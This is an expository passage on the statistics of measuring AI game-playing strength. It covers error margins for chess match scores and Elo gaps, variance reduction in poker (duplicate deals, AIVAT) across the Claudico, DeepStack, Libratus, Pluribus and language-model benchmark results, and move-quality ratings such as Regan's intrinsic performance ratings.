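Deep Blue's 3½–2½ win over Kasparov in 1997 included three draws. The score of 58% converts to a lead of 58 points. Estimating the error takes one change to the earlier calculation, because a drawn game is always worth half a point and therefore varies less than a game that someone must win. If d is the share of games drawn, the standard error of the score becomes

√((p(1 − p) − d/4)/n)

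For this match p(1 − p) is 0.243 and d/4 is 0.125, so the three draws remove about half of the variance. The 95% range for the score is 31% to 86%, which corresponds to a rating gap of about −140 to +310 points. Six games without draws can't produce the same percentage, but if they could, the range would be −250 to +660 points.

Both ranges are rough because they apply the bell curve to only six games. The formula fails if every game is a draw. David and colleagues mention a 2003 match in which the program Hiarcs drew all four games with the grandmaster Evgeny Bareev. The estimated gap and the calculated error are both zero, but four draws don't prove that the two players are exactly equal.

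In longer matches, the formula works well and the gain in precision is substantial. David and colleagues also played their own program against the one it had learned from. Their program won 544½–455½ over 1,000 games, a lead of 31 rating points with a margin of error of 17. Without draws, the margin of error would have been 22. The difference implies that about 40% of the games were drawn.

Neither the score nor the Elo gap shows how many games were drawn, and the draw rate can change with the test set-up. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) had copies of Stockfish play each other at a low strength setting, and 1.1% of the games were drawn. When they repeated the experiment with a different computer and newly written control software, 18.8% were drawn. Calculating the error of a chess result therefore requires the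 separate numbers of wins, draws and losses.

### Errors that more games do not remove

A match measures the gap between two players directly. To place the winner on a rating list, one has to add that gap to the loser's rating, which has its own error. Obscuro's lead of 241 points over an opponent rated 2318 suggests a rating of 2559. Chess.com uses the Glicko system, in which each rating has a rating deviation (RD) that shows how confident the site is in it, according to the help page *How do ratings work on Chess.com*. Suppose the opponent's RD was 50 and the match's standard error was 97. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, so the standard error of Obscuro's rating would be √(97² + 50²), or about 109. After 2,000 games at the same score, the match would contribute an error of only 10 points, but the total would still be 51.

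The opponent's rating is also likely to be too high, because the player at the top of a list of thousands is usually both very strong and somewhat lucky.

Under the ordinary Elo system, a player's rating keeps fluctuating around its true value however many games they play, because each new result moves it by an amount proportional to a fixed factor, K. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, estimates that the difference between two established ratings has a standard error of about √(174 × K). FIDE uses a K of 10 for players who have reached 2400, which makes the standard error about 42 points. In March 2026, adjacent players in FIDE's top 20 were less than 20 points apart, so their order was far from certain.

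This noise also makes the rating formula overestimate the higher-rated player's expected score. A player who appears to lead by 200 points has often had some luck, so the true lead is smaller on average. Szczecinski corrects for this by flattening the curve that converts rating gaps into expected scores, and cites Sonas's earlier analysis of chess results, which found that the scale needed stretching by about 25%. With that correction, a 200-point lead predicts a score of 72% instead of 76%.

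Ratings from different groups of players, known as *rating pools*, are also hard to compare. The Elo formula uses only rating differences, so adding 500 points to everyone in a pool would change no predictions, and someone has to choose where the scale starts. Rigaux and Kashima set the average in their pool of programs at 1000, and on that scale one of their models reached 2105, with a margin of 42. They then had the same model play 100 to 200 games at each of three speeds on Lichess, a public chess site. It was rated 1884 in rapid, 1829 in blitz and 1991 in bullet, the fastest format. The model had the least time per move in bullet, so its highest rating probably reflects the other players in that pool more than its own strength.

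The margin of 42 points covers only luck within the first pool. Playing more games there would narrow it but would not make 2105 any more comparable to the Lichess ratings. Comparing ratings across two pools requires some of the same players to compete in both. Likewise, Obscuro's implied 2559 is a rating on chess.com's Fog of War list. It does not make Obscuro the equal of a grandmaster with 2559 on FIDE's list, who plays a different game against different people.

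Sometimes even a single pool does not fit on one scale. Flick and colleagues tested three strength settings of Stockfish against one another. The middle setting beat the lowest 200–0, which puts it at least 730 points ahead by the method used for shutouts. The highest setting scored 93.8% against the middle one, a lead of about 470 points. If Elo gaps added up, the highest setting should have been at least 1,200 points ahead of the lowest. In 400 direct games it scored 93.9%, a lead of only 474 points, with a range of 417 to 555. The results are transitive, since each setting beat the ones below it, but no set of three ratings can reproduce all three results. More games would measure each gap more precisely and make the mismatch clearer.

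## Poker: how luck hides skill and how it can be removed

Unlike a game of chess or Go, which always starts from the same position, a hand of poker starts from a random deal. The luck of the cards adds so much noise that even 80,000 hands may not be enough to tell which side is better. Poker researchers have found ways to subtract much of this luck from a result, and their best methods reduce the number of hands needed by a factor of ten or more.

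### A small edge in a wide spread

In heads-up no-limit hold'em, two players start each hand with forced bets called the small blind and the big blind. Each player then gets two private cards, and they share up to five public cards over up to four rounds of betting. In research matches, the big blind is usually 100 chips, and both players start every hand with 20,000 chips, or 200 big blinds. A player's loss on a single hand can therefore range from one big blind or less, after folding at once, to 200 big blinds, after betting everything.

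Players express a win rate in bb/100, the number of big blinds won per hundred hands. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong professionals win about 5 bb/100, which is a twentieth of a big blind per hand. The results of single hands vary far more than that. In *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), a program played a million hands against a copy of itself, and its results had a standard deviation of about 26 per hand. The paper gives no unit, but it is evidently the big blind, because a match it analyses between professionals and the program DeepStack implies a standard deviation of 24 big blinds. The standard deviation of a single hand is therefore about 500 times a professional's edge.

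After n hands, the standard error of a win rate in bb/100 is 100 × 26/√n, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that:

95% margin ≈ 5,100/√n bb/100

The last column of the table gives the chance that a player with a true edge of 5 bb/100 is ahead in chips when the match ends.

| Hands | 95% margin (bb/100) | Better player is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±510 | 51% |
| 5,000 | ±72 | 55% |
| 80,000 | ±18 | 71% |
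| 1,000,000 | ±5 | 97% |

Measuring a win rate to within 5 big blinds per 100 hands takes about a million hands. Each professional in the Claudico match played 20,000 hands in two weeks, so one person would need 50 such matches to play that many.

Contests between humans are rarely long enough to separate skill from luck. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) mentions two high-profile challenges of 15,000 hands each. Doug Polk beat Ben Sulsky by 24.67 bb/100 in one, and Dong Kim beat Nick Frame by 13.87 bb/100 in the other. If the results of those hands varied as much as the programs' results did, the margin of error was ±42 bb/100 and neither win was statistically significant.

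### Claudico and the disputed tie

Polk and Kim played Claudico in 2015 alongside two other professionals, Bjorn Li and Jason Les. The organisers tried to limit the role of luck with *duplicate* deals, in which the same cards are played twice with the sides reversed. They paired Polk with Les and Kim with Li, and put the members of each pair in different rooms. Claudico held the same cards against Les that Polk held against Claudico.

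In an example from Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, one human holds two aces against the computer's two kings and wins $5,000. The other human holds the kings against the computer's aces and loses $10,000. The computer is $5,000 ahead over the two hands, which suggests that it played both sides of the deal better, even though the first human's win looks like good play on its own.

Duplicate deals cancel only the luck that both tables share. If one table folds early and the other bets everything on the last card, nothing offsets the luck of that card.

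The professionals won by 9.16 bb/100, which Ganzfried calls "relatively decisive" and reports as significant at the 90% level but not at the 95% level. If the test was two-sided, the standard error was between 4.7 and 5.6 bb/100, which implies a spread of 13 to 16 big blinds per hand. The usual spread is 26, so duplicate deals reduced the effect of luck about as much as playing three times as many hands would have. On the same assumption, the 95% interval for the professionals' lead runs from just below zero to an upper limit of 18 to 20 bb/100. That range barely includes both a tie and a lead nearly four times a strong professional's usual edge.

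As the last hands were being dealt, Tuomas Sandholm, who led Claudico's development, insisted that the match was a draw. Polk disagreed, telling the Los Angeles Times that the scientists would not have had the same attitude "if the shoe was on the other foot." The newspaper's article, *Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros* (2015), also reports that the humans came out ahead on nine of the 13 full days. That is weaker evidence than the chips, because the humans would win nine or more days 13% of the time even if the two sides were equal.

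The total amount bet is the wrong yardstick for a lead in poker. Sandholm also argued that the lead was less than half of 1% of the $170 million bet during the match, as Crowe (2015) reports in *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*. But that total comes to about 21 big blinds per hand, so a strong professional who wins 5 bb/100 keeps less than a quarter of 1% of it and, by this standard, would tie with almost everyone.

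The University of Alberta had avoided such an argument in 2007, when its program Polaris played two professionals at limit hold'em, a variant with two fixed bet sizes. The players knew in advance what would count as a draw. According to the university's *The First Man-Machine*, a 500-hand session was a draw unless one side finished at least 25 small bets ahead, a small bet being the lower of the two sizes. The humans won two sessions, drew one and lost one.

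The individual scores in the Claudico match are much less reliable than the total. Spice and Watts list Li at +$529,033, Polk at +$213,671, Kim at +$70,491 and Les at −$80,482. Les was the only player who lost to Claudico, but he and Polk played opposite sides of the same deals, so some of Polk's gain and Les's loss may have come from the cards. Duplicate deals reduce this luck only when the scores of a pair are added together. Polk and Les together won 3.3 big blinds per 100 hands, and Kim and Li together won 15.

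Partway through the match, Ganzfried and the other developers removed some of Claudico's very large bets after noticing that it often bluffed with unsuitable cards. Kim later told Ganzfried that Claudico had been making a profit on the large bets. Polk was $400,368 ahead after the first week and finished with little more than half of that. Crowe links the drop to a change of strategy, but luck could also explain it. If Polk played about 10,000 hands in each half, the standard error of each half's result was about $260,000.

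### Subtracting the luck of the cards

Duplicate deals require a second player and a second room. A calculation can remove some of the same luck from a single hand. The analyst needs a *value function*, a rule that estimates how many big blinds a situation is worth to a player. The correction then takes away whatever the deal added to that estimate:

corrected result = result − (estimated value after the deal − average estimated value before it)

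If a player is dealt two aces, the estimate rises and the correction lowers the result, while poor cards have the opposite effect. Statisticians call a quantity used in this way a *control variate*. It must have a known average and a strong correlation with the result. With a correlation of r, the best possible correction reduces the standard deviation to √(1 − r²) times its original value. A correlation of 0.57 reduces it by 18%, and a correlation of 0.87 halves it.

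Burch and colleagues tested a version of this method called MIVAT on hands played between two copies of a program. It reduced the standard deviation from 26.0 to 21.3 big blinds, so about two-thirds as many hands gave the same precision. The remaining spread came partly from the players' random choices. A good poker player bluffs at random so that opponents can't learn to predict the bluffs, which makes bluffing at the right moment as much luck as being dealt a good card.

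### AIVAT and one small hand

AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) also corrects for the random choices of any player whose strategy is known. A program's developers can get the probability of each of its actions from the program itself, but nobody can state the exact probability that a human will bluff.

Suppose a program gets a strong hand half the time and a weak one otherwise. It always bets the strong hand and wins 4 big blinds. With the weak hand, it bluffs one time in four and wins 1 big blind; otherwise it gives up and loses 3. Its true average gain is 1 big blind per hand.

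The value function estimates a strong hand at +3 and a weak one at −2, so the average before the deal is +0.5. The correction subtracts 2.5 after a strong hand is dealt and adds 2.5 after a weak one, because those are the amounts by which the deal raised or lowered the estimate. With a weak hand, the function estimates a bluff at +1 and giving up at −3. The average, weighted by how often the program does each, is −2. A bluff is 3 better than that average and giving up is 1 worse, so the correction subtracts 3 after a bluff and adds 1 after giving up.

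| What happened | Chance | Result | Card correction | Choice correction | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong hand, bets | 50% | +4 | −2.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Weak hand, bluffs | 12.5% | +1 | +2.5 | −3 | +0.5 |
| Weak hand, gives up | 37.5% | −3 | +2.5 | +1 | +0.5 |

Weighted by their chances, the results average +1 both before and after correction. The standard deviation falls from 3.2 to 0.5.

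The average does not change because each kind of correction averages zero. One kind subtracts 2.5 on half of the deals and adds 2.5 on the other half. Another, which applies to weak hands, subtracts 3 a quarter of the time and adds 1 the rest of the time. The average stays the same however poor the estimates are. In the example, the function put the strong hand at +3 when it was worth +4. If it had put the hand at +10, the corrected results would have been −2 with a strong hand and +4 with a weak one. They would still average +1, but with a standard deviation of 3, so almost all of the benefit would be gone. Statisticians call the method *unbiased* because bad estimates add noise without shifting the average. For the same reason, players cannot improve their expected score by adapting their play to the correction.

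AIVAT also draws evidence about many deals from one, by replacing the result of the actual hand with an average over all the hands the program could have held, weighted by how likely each was to produce the program's bets. This works because a human opponent cannot see the program's cards, and so would have acted the same way whichever cards it held, provided it made the same bets.

Burch and colleagues measured how much each step helped in the million hands of self-play. The last column applies the earlier margin formula to their figures.

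| Method | Standard deviation per hand (big blinds) | Hands for a margin of ±5 bb/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips won | 26.0 | 1,040,000 |
| Corrected for cards (MIVAT) | 21.3 | 700,000 |
| MIVAT, averaged over possible hands | 16.1 | 400,000 |
| AIVAT | 8.1 | 100,000 |

The value function in this test was too crude to distinguish most card situations. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker used in research, the researchers could calculate values almost exactly, and AIVAT removed 99.8% of the spread with one player's strategy known. When the other player called and raised at random instead of playing well, the values fitted the game less closely and the reduction was between 48% and 75%.

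### DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus

The University of Alberta's DeepStack estimates the value of a situation as part of choosing each move, so it already had a much better value function. In November and December 2016, it played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals from 17 countries. AIVAT's correction for luck reduced the standard deviation of the results by 85%. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the paper reports that the method needs 44 times fewer games (1/0.15² ≈ 44). But the paper's margins, ±22 bb/100 before correction and ±4 after, imply only about 30 times fewer.

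The table shows DeepStack's results, with 95% margins, against four of the 11 players who completed the requested 3,000 hands and against the whole group.

| Opponent | Chips won (bb/100) | After AIVAT (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | −51.5 ± 57.5 | +7.0 ± 11.9 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | −8.7 ± 75.3 | +41.1 ± 13.8 |
| Phil Laak | +77.4 ± 67.7 | +21.2 ± 14.3 |
| Muskan Sethi | +214.4 ± 101.9 | +100.9 ± 18.4 |
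| All 33 players | +49.2 ± 22.0 | +48.6 ± 4.0 |

Three of the 11 players finished ahead of DeepStack in chips. After AIVAT corrected for luck, DeepStack led all 11, and its lead was significant against everyone except Sturc. Burch and colleagues write in their abstract that AIVAT "enabled" the first significant AI victory over professionals at no-limit hold'em, but the uncorrected total was already more than four standard errors from zero. AIVAT's contribution was to give usable results for individual players after a few hours of play.

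DeepStack's lead of 49 bb/100 is enormous. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) puts Claudico's loss at about 9 bb/100 and cites a description of it as a "huge margin of victory". A player who folds every hand loses 75 bb/100, the average of the two blinds. DeepStack's opponents lost about two-thirds of that, which suggests that many of them were not strong heads-up players, and measuring the lead precisely cannot correct for the choice of opponents.

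DeepStack also played 28 *freezeouts*, in which the players keep their stacks from hand to hand until one has lost everything. It won 14 and lost 14, which gives an estimated win probability of 50%, plus or minus about 20 percentage points. Burch and colleagues applied AIVAT with a simple value function, each player's share of the chips, and estimated the win probability at 59%, plus or minus 1.8 points. That corresponds to an Elo gap of 63 points, despite the even score. An estimate based only on wins and losses would need nearly 3,000 freezeouts to reach the same margin.

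Libratus played four heads-up specialists in January 2017. The match ran from morning to evening for 20 days, with a prize pool of $200,000, according to Kim and Sandholm (2026) in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*. Libratus won $1,766,250 over 120,000 hands, which is 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) at a big blind of 100 chips. Without variance reduction, the margin of error would have been about ±15 bb/100, making the lead borderline significant. The organisers used a variance reduction method that Burch and colleagues describe as more basic than AIVAT. If it worked as well as the duplicate deals in the Claudico match, the lead was more than three standard errors from zero. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) confirms that the result was significant.

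Libratus's margin is less than a third of DeepStack's, but the two programs faced different people, so we can't tell from the margins which is stronger. Comparing them would require the same opponents or a direct match.

Pluribus, a program for six-player poker by Noam Brown and Sandholm, played five professionals at a time in 2019. It lost chips over 10,000 hands, but after AIVAT corrected for luck, the result was a significant win. Kim and Sandholm call this application "particularly striking". It is also the case in which the conclusion depends most on the correction, because the uncorrected result was a loss.

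Kim and Sandholm used the Pluribus hands to show how the method can go wrong. In the example above, the corrections average zero because the estimates for strong and weak hands were fixed before the deal. An analyst who chose the estimates afterwards could make the correction whatever they liked. Kim and Sandholm did this by computer, fitting the value function to hands already in the data. When they minimised the spread, all 14 players had estimated win rates above 200 bb/100, even though one player's gain in poker is another's loss. When they maximised the evidence for a chosen conclusion, they got overwhelming statistical support both for Pluribus having won and for Pluribus having lost.

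Kim and Sandholm stress that the original Pluribus analysis was correct, and recommend choosing the value function before looking at the data. Outsiders can't fully repeat the original analysis because the published records contain the hands but not the probabilities with which Pluribus chose its actions. Kim and Sandholm could therefore correct only for luck in the cards. They reduced the number of hands needed by up to a further 43% by giving less weight to hands for which the value function's estimates were uncertain. This weighting can introduce some bias.

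Very small edges remain hard to measure even with AIVAT. Zhao, Yan and colleagues report in *AlphaHoldem* that their program beat DeepStack by a statistically significant 1.7 bb/100, in a study of 200,000 hands that also included another opponent. DeepStack's match against humans had a corrected standard deviation of about 4.3 big blinds per hand, which would give a margin of error of ±1.9 bb/100 even if all 200,000 hands had been against DeepStack. The result can therefore be significant only if the correction removed more luck than AIVAT did against humans, which may be possible when both players are programs.

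### Language models against one strong opponent

The GTO Wizard Benchmark, published in March 2026, replaces human opponents with a fixed program, GTO Wizard AI, that anyone can play online. This commercial program beat Slumbot, the last champion of the annual competition for poker programs, by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. Provost and colleagues had language models play 5,000 hands each against it, and all of them lost. The researchers corrected the results with AIVAT, using the program's own strategy.

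| Model | Chips won (bb/100) | After AIVAT (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −22.2 | −18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.5 | −22.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 |

Judging by chips, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had beaten one of the strongest poker programs in the world, and the model that led after correction was only sixth. The paper's appendix allows a reader to follow the correction for GPT-5.4. The model won 29.1 bb/100 in chips. Averaged over all the hands that GTO Wizard AI could have held, the gain fell to 5.5. The model had been lucky with the cards, which was worth 9.6, and with its opponent's random choices, which was worth 13.8:

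5.5 − 9.6 − 13.8 ≈ −17.8

Provost and colleagues report the best result as −16 ± 3. They describe the figure after the ± as a standard deviation of the match, which would make it a standard error. For most of the models, though, that figure is 1.96 times the one in the appendix, so it looks like a 95% margin. For the three leading models, the figures are the same in both tables, so it is unclear whether they are standard errors or 95% margins.

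The results don't separate the top three models, whether the reported errors are standard errors or 95% margins. GPT-5.3 leads GPT-5.4 by 1.8 bb/100, and their errors of 3.0 and 3.7 combine to √(3.0² + 3.7²), or 4.8, so the lead is less than half the combined error. The third model is 2.1 bb/100 behind the first, with a combined error of 4.9. Neither Claude model is clearly behind the leader. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the highest-ranked model that is clearly behind.

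If the gap of 1.8 is real, about 36,000 hands per model would be enough to make it significant on the more favourable reading, and about 137,000 on the less favourable one. At the prices Provost and colleagues paid, playing that many hands would cost $21,000 or $81,000 for the two models.

Larger differences are easy to see at 5,000 hands. GPT-4 lost 136 bb/100, so the gap between it and GPT-5.3 is many times the error. Grok 4's loss of 60 bb/100 was indistinguishable from the 65 lost by a program that folds whenever it can.

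*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 ± 2.5 bb/100 with an ordinary prompt. That is 2.8 better than GPT-5.3's result, but the difference is again smaller than the combined error of 3.9. With advice written by poker experts and chosen to fit each situation, GPT-5.5 lost 5.7 ± 2.1, clearly less than Slumbot had. The improvement of 7.5 over the ordinary prompt is significant even if the printed errors are standard errors. On its *AI Poker Leaderboard*, GTO Wizard invites developers to test their models and states that no major language model has won.

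The benchmark misses some mistakes because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponent. It aims for a strategy that no opponent can beat in the long run. Provost and colleagues compare this with rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against someone who picks at random but would lose every game to anyone who noticed the habit. A model's score against GTO Wizard AI therefore does not show how much the model would lose to an opponent that studied its play.

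That loss can be very large. Moravčík and colleagues describe a test that used a method built to find weaknesses against four programs from the annual computer competition, including leading entries from 2016. All four could be beaten by more than 300 bb/100, four times what a player loses by folding every hand.

### Public events for language models

PokerBattle.ai, a public contest between language models in 2025, lasted 3,799 hands. In a two-player match of that length, a win rate calculated from chip counts without correcting for luck has a margin of error of ±83 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). A player with a professional's edge of 5 bb/100 would finish ahead only 55% of the time.

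Kaggle added poker to its Game Arena in February 2026. As with chess, it combined a streamed knockout with a separate leaderboard. According to *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), the top eight models on the poker leaderboard met on 2 February, the semi-finals were on 3 February, and the final was on 4 February. Polk, who had played Claudico 11 years earlier, was one of the commentators. Kaggle planned to release the full leaderboard after the final.

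The winner of an eight-player knockout has to win three matches in a row. Suppose each match lasts 10,000 hands, the player who wins more chips wins the match, and one model has an edge of 5 bb/100 over all the others. That model wins a match 58% of the time and the tournament 19% of the time. One of eight equal players would win the tournament 12.5% of the time, so when the edges are this small, winning it is only weak evidence that a model is the best. With an edge of 50 bb/100, the same model would win the tournament 92% of the time.

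The benchmark results suggest that gaps between language models can be tens of big blinds per 100 hands, but two models' losses to GTO Wizard AI do not show how they would do against each other. A leaderboard based on many hands between every pair of models measures that directly. It also ranks the seven models that did not win the knockout, including any that lost only because of bad luck.

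## Evidence inside the games: move quality and expert judgement

When a colleague suggested that Lee Sedol might have beaten AlphaGo in another week, Simon objected that a game of Go consists of hundreds of individual decisions, which would mean that five games contain far more evidence than five coin tosses. The moves do hold evidence that the score leaves out, but less than their number implies, because each result already sums up the moves that led to it.

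In a simple model, each player makes 100 moves and the player with the higher total quality wins. For each pair of moves, one by each player, the difference in quality favours the better player by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Over 100 pairs, the expected lead is 10 and its standard deviation is √100, also 10. The better player therefore loses only when the lead falls more than one standard deviation below its expected value, and wins 84% of games.

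A tiny edge on each move can therefore add up to a large edge over the hundreds of decisions in a game. The earlier calculations for the 4–1 score already allow for this, because they treat AlphaGo's win probability as unknown, without assuming how much of it comes from skill.

A result doesn't show the size of the winner's lead, but a judge who could grade every move exactly would recover it. In this model, the moves of five games between near-equals give as much evidence as about eight results. That rises to 11 results if the better player wins 84% of games, and to 38 at 98%. Real moves give less evidence, because no judge grades them exactly and several in a row often belong to one plan.

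### Intrinsic Performance Ratings

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and International Master, took up computer chess after a cheating allegation at the 2006 world championship, according to *Doing Science Faithfully* (2026). His *Intrinsic Performance Rating*, or IPR, estimates a player's Elo rating from the moves alone. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, set out the model, and Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, added the conversion to a rating. The procedure has five steps:

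1. A chess program, Rybka 3, looks about 13 half-moves ahead and values all the reasonable moves in each position, in units of a pawn. The analysis skips the first eight turns, repeated positions and positions in which one side is more than three pawns ahead.
2. A logarithmic scale shrinks errors made when one side is already ahead, because people are less careful then. Losing half a pawn from a level position counts as 0.41, and losing it from a two-pawn lead counts as 0.18.
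3. A formula gives the probability that a player will choose each move. If δ is the scaled error of a move, the formula sets y = e^(−(δ/s)^c), and the move's probability is that of the best move raised to the power 1/y. The number s describes how well the player senses small differences, and c how consistently the player avoids bad moves.
4. The computer finds the s and c that best fit the moves the player chose.
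5. It then calculates the average error that a player with this s and c would make on a fixed set of world championship games, and converts it to a rating: IPR = 3571 − 15,413 × average error.

The formula also shows that a single move is weak evidence of a player's strength. Suppose a position has two legal moves, one that keeps the game level and one that loses a pawn. With values fitted to players at each rating, the model predicts that players rated 2700 will find the right move 90% of the time and players rated 2000 will find it 81% of the time. Finding it therefore favours the higher rating by a factor of only 1.1.

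The differences between playing levels are clear over thousands of moves. The figures in the table are from Regan (2013), in *Statistics and Analytics in Chess*, except the bottom row, which is from Regan and Haworth. A match is a move that is also the program's first choice.

| Elo rating | Average error per move (scaled pawns) | Moves that match |
|---|---|---|
| 2800 | 0.048 | 57.8% |
| 2700 | 0.055 | 56.3% |
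| 2600 | 0.063 | 54.8% |
| 2400 | 0.077 | 51.8% |
| 2200 | 0.091 | 48.8% |
| 2000 | 0.105 | 45.8% |
| 1600 | 0.137 | 42.9% |

A 2800 player chooses the same move as the program only 1.5 percentage points more often than a 2700 player. Over 200 moves, about what one side plays in a six-game match, the standard error of the matching rate is 3.5 points. Reducing the 95% margin of error to 1.5 points requires about 4,200 moves.

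### What a few games give

Regan's argument for the method is that 50 games are a small sample, but at 30 relevant moves each they contain 1,500 decisions. The published error ranges do not show much gain in precision over using game results. For the 2001 Dortmund tournament, with 1,593 moves, the 95% range is ±115 rating points. This includes a 40% widening that Regan recommends because the model's own ranges proved too narrow. The results of 50 games without draws give a margin of about ±96 points, if the opponents' ratings are accurate.

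An IPR's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on an opponent's rating, so Regan can rate a tournament from 1896, or a machine that played only a handful of games against people. His ratings for five contests between machines and leading grandmasters appear below, with margins of two standard errors. Deep Thought was the forerunner of Deep Blue.

| Contest | Machine's score | Machine's IPR | Opponent's IPR |
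|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought–Kasparov, 1989 | 0–2 | 2265 ± 815 | 2445 ± 340 |
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1996 | 2–4 | 2915 ± 200 | 2610 ± 235 |
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1997 | 3½–2½ | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 |
| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, 2002 | 4–4 | 3055 ± 140 | 2885 ± 155 |
| Hydra–Adams, 2005 | 5½–½ | 3160 ± 115 | 2825 ± 175 |

Estimated from the quality of the moves, Deep Blue's rating in the 1997 match was 265 points higher than Kasparov's. The errors of the two ratings combine to √(190² + 260²), or about 320, so the range runs from −55 to +585. The range based on the match score is narrower, at −140 to +310, partly because three games were drawn. Both ranges include zero, so the two players may have been equally strong.

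Deep Blue's intrinsic performance rating (IPR), which is based on its moves, was also about 300 points higher than Kasparov's in 1996, when it lost the match. Kasparov may have been lucky, but Regan gives two other reasons for caution. An IPR measures a player's accuracy more than the problems they set the opponent. It also measures accuracy by similarity to Rybka 3, which another chess program may resemble in ways unrelated to strength.

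Three games can be enough for a rough estimate. *A Tiebreak Win and the Problem of Draws* (2018) puts Magnus Carlsen at 2945 ± 190 in the three rapid games that decided the 2018 world championship. It puts his opponent, Fabiano Caruana, at 2575, with "huge error bars" because fewer than 100 of his moves counted.

Ratings based on a player's moves can differ widely from ratings based on results over one tournament. For the 2011 Canadian Open, Regan lists both ratings for 31 strong players, and the two differ by more than 200 points for 12 of them. One player was rated 2260 from results and 2715 from moves. Regan also played in the event, and his rating from moves was 257 points higher than his rating from results. Both kinds of rating are noisy over so few games, so these differences don't show which is more accurate.

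Move quality can still improve ratings when used alongside results. In *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess*, Zhou, Fu and Yang (2026) added a correction for move quality to ordinary Elo updates and found that the ratings followed changes in skill faster. They limited the size of the correction because a single move is a noisy measure of skill.

### Who can judge the judge?

A judge weaker than the player will mark some of the player's best moves as errors. Regan and Haworth estimated that Rybka 3, at the depth they used, played at only about 2650 to 2700. Its grades still separated players rated 1600 to 2700, because many of its misjudgements average out over thousands of moves. They may not average out for much stronger players, and Regan expects the method to stop distinguishing between levels somewhere below 3100.

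In March 2016, Simon's hundreds of decisions were on record for AlphaGo, but nobody could yet grade them reliably. IEEE Spectrum's *AlphaGo Wins Final Game In Match Against Champion Go Player* notes that Go lacks reliable rules of thumb for grading positions, and no other program was as strong as AlphaGo. During the match, Regan asked in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016) who besides AlphaGo could check the human commentators' opinions. Games can be graded later, once a suitable program exists, as Deep Blue's were with Rybka.

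Even a perfect judge has to allow for the difficulty of the positions. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal tied for first place at Montreal in 1979. Tal matched the program's choice on 61.6% of moves, the highest rate in the tournament, and Karpov on 49.9%, the lowest. According to Regan, the model predicts 56.8% for Tal's positions and 51.0% for Karpov's, so about half of the difference came from the positions they reached. In the positions Stockfish 4 faced, a player rated 2700 would match less than 47% of the time. Without an adjustment for the positions, the table would put that player below 2100.

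Regan's model adjusts for this by using the values of all the alternatives, but *Game Intelligence* (2023) points out that engines calculate those values as if they were playing against themselves. A move that sets a human opponent a hard problem can therefore count as an error even if it wins the game. Totals also don't show where the errors occurred. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) shows that a cheat who uses an engine only in the hardest positions can have the same overall matching rate as an honest player.

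Individual style causes errors in strength estimates that more games by the same player do not remove, because the same habits recur. *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (2025) describes a program that estimates a Go player's rank from the moves of 15 games. It was right 87.5% of the time when the games came from different players of the same rank, whose habits average out, but only 63.2% when they all came from one player. The corresponding figures for chess were 81.5% and 60.4%.

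Rating estimates from a single game can be badly wrong. *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM* (2024) reports a very fast game between players rated 2922 and 3163, whose ratings a neural network estimated at 1459 and 1460. Most of the network's training games came from players rated around 1500, and few came from top players.

Measures of move quality can underrate a system that plays safe when ahead. AlphaGo chose the move with the highest estimated probability of winning, whatever the margin, so it would give up several points to remove a small risk. A judge who counted points would record such moves as errors. For the same reason, Lee's deficit of about two and a half points in the fifth game does not show that the players were close in strength. Regan's logarithmic scale reduces this problem in chess, but he and Haworth fitted it to the way people play with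 a lead, and a program may play differently.

### The system's own estimate

At every move, AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning by combining a neural network's evaluation with the results of fast simulated games. Plotted over a whole game, these estimates form a *win-probability trace*, which can show whether a win was built up steadily or depended on a late blunder. In the second game in Seoul, some expert commentators judged Lee to be ahead for several stretches, while AlphaGo's evaluation reportedly showed a steady advantage for AlphaGo in the closing phase.

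A steady trace is weaker evidence of superiority than it looks. Suppose two players are equal and the trace accurately gives one player's chance of winning, so it starts at 50% and its expected future value always equals its current value. The chance that it falls to 40% before it reaches 100% is 0.5/0.6, or five in six. The player still wins 40% of the games in which it falls that far, and those wins make up a third of all games. Since the player wins half of all games, the remaining sixth are wins in which the trace never fell to 40%. A third of the player's wins would therefore look comfortable throughout, even though the players are equal.

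Each point on a trace is a small revision of the one before, so hundreds of points are not hundreds of independent observations. A trace is also wrong whenever the system misjudges the position. AIVAT, the poker correction, avoids this problem because its average stays right even when the value estimates are bad. In the fourth game, AlphaGo missed the correct reply to Lee's move 78, and Hassabis wrote at the time that its estimate reflected the mistake only around move 87. For several moves, the trace showed AlphaGo comfortably ahead when it was losing.

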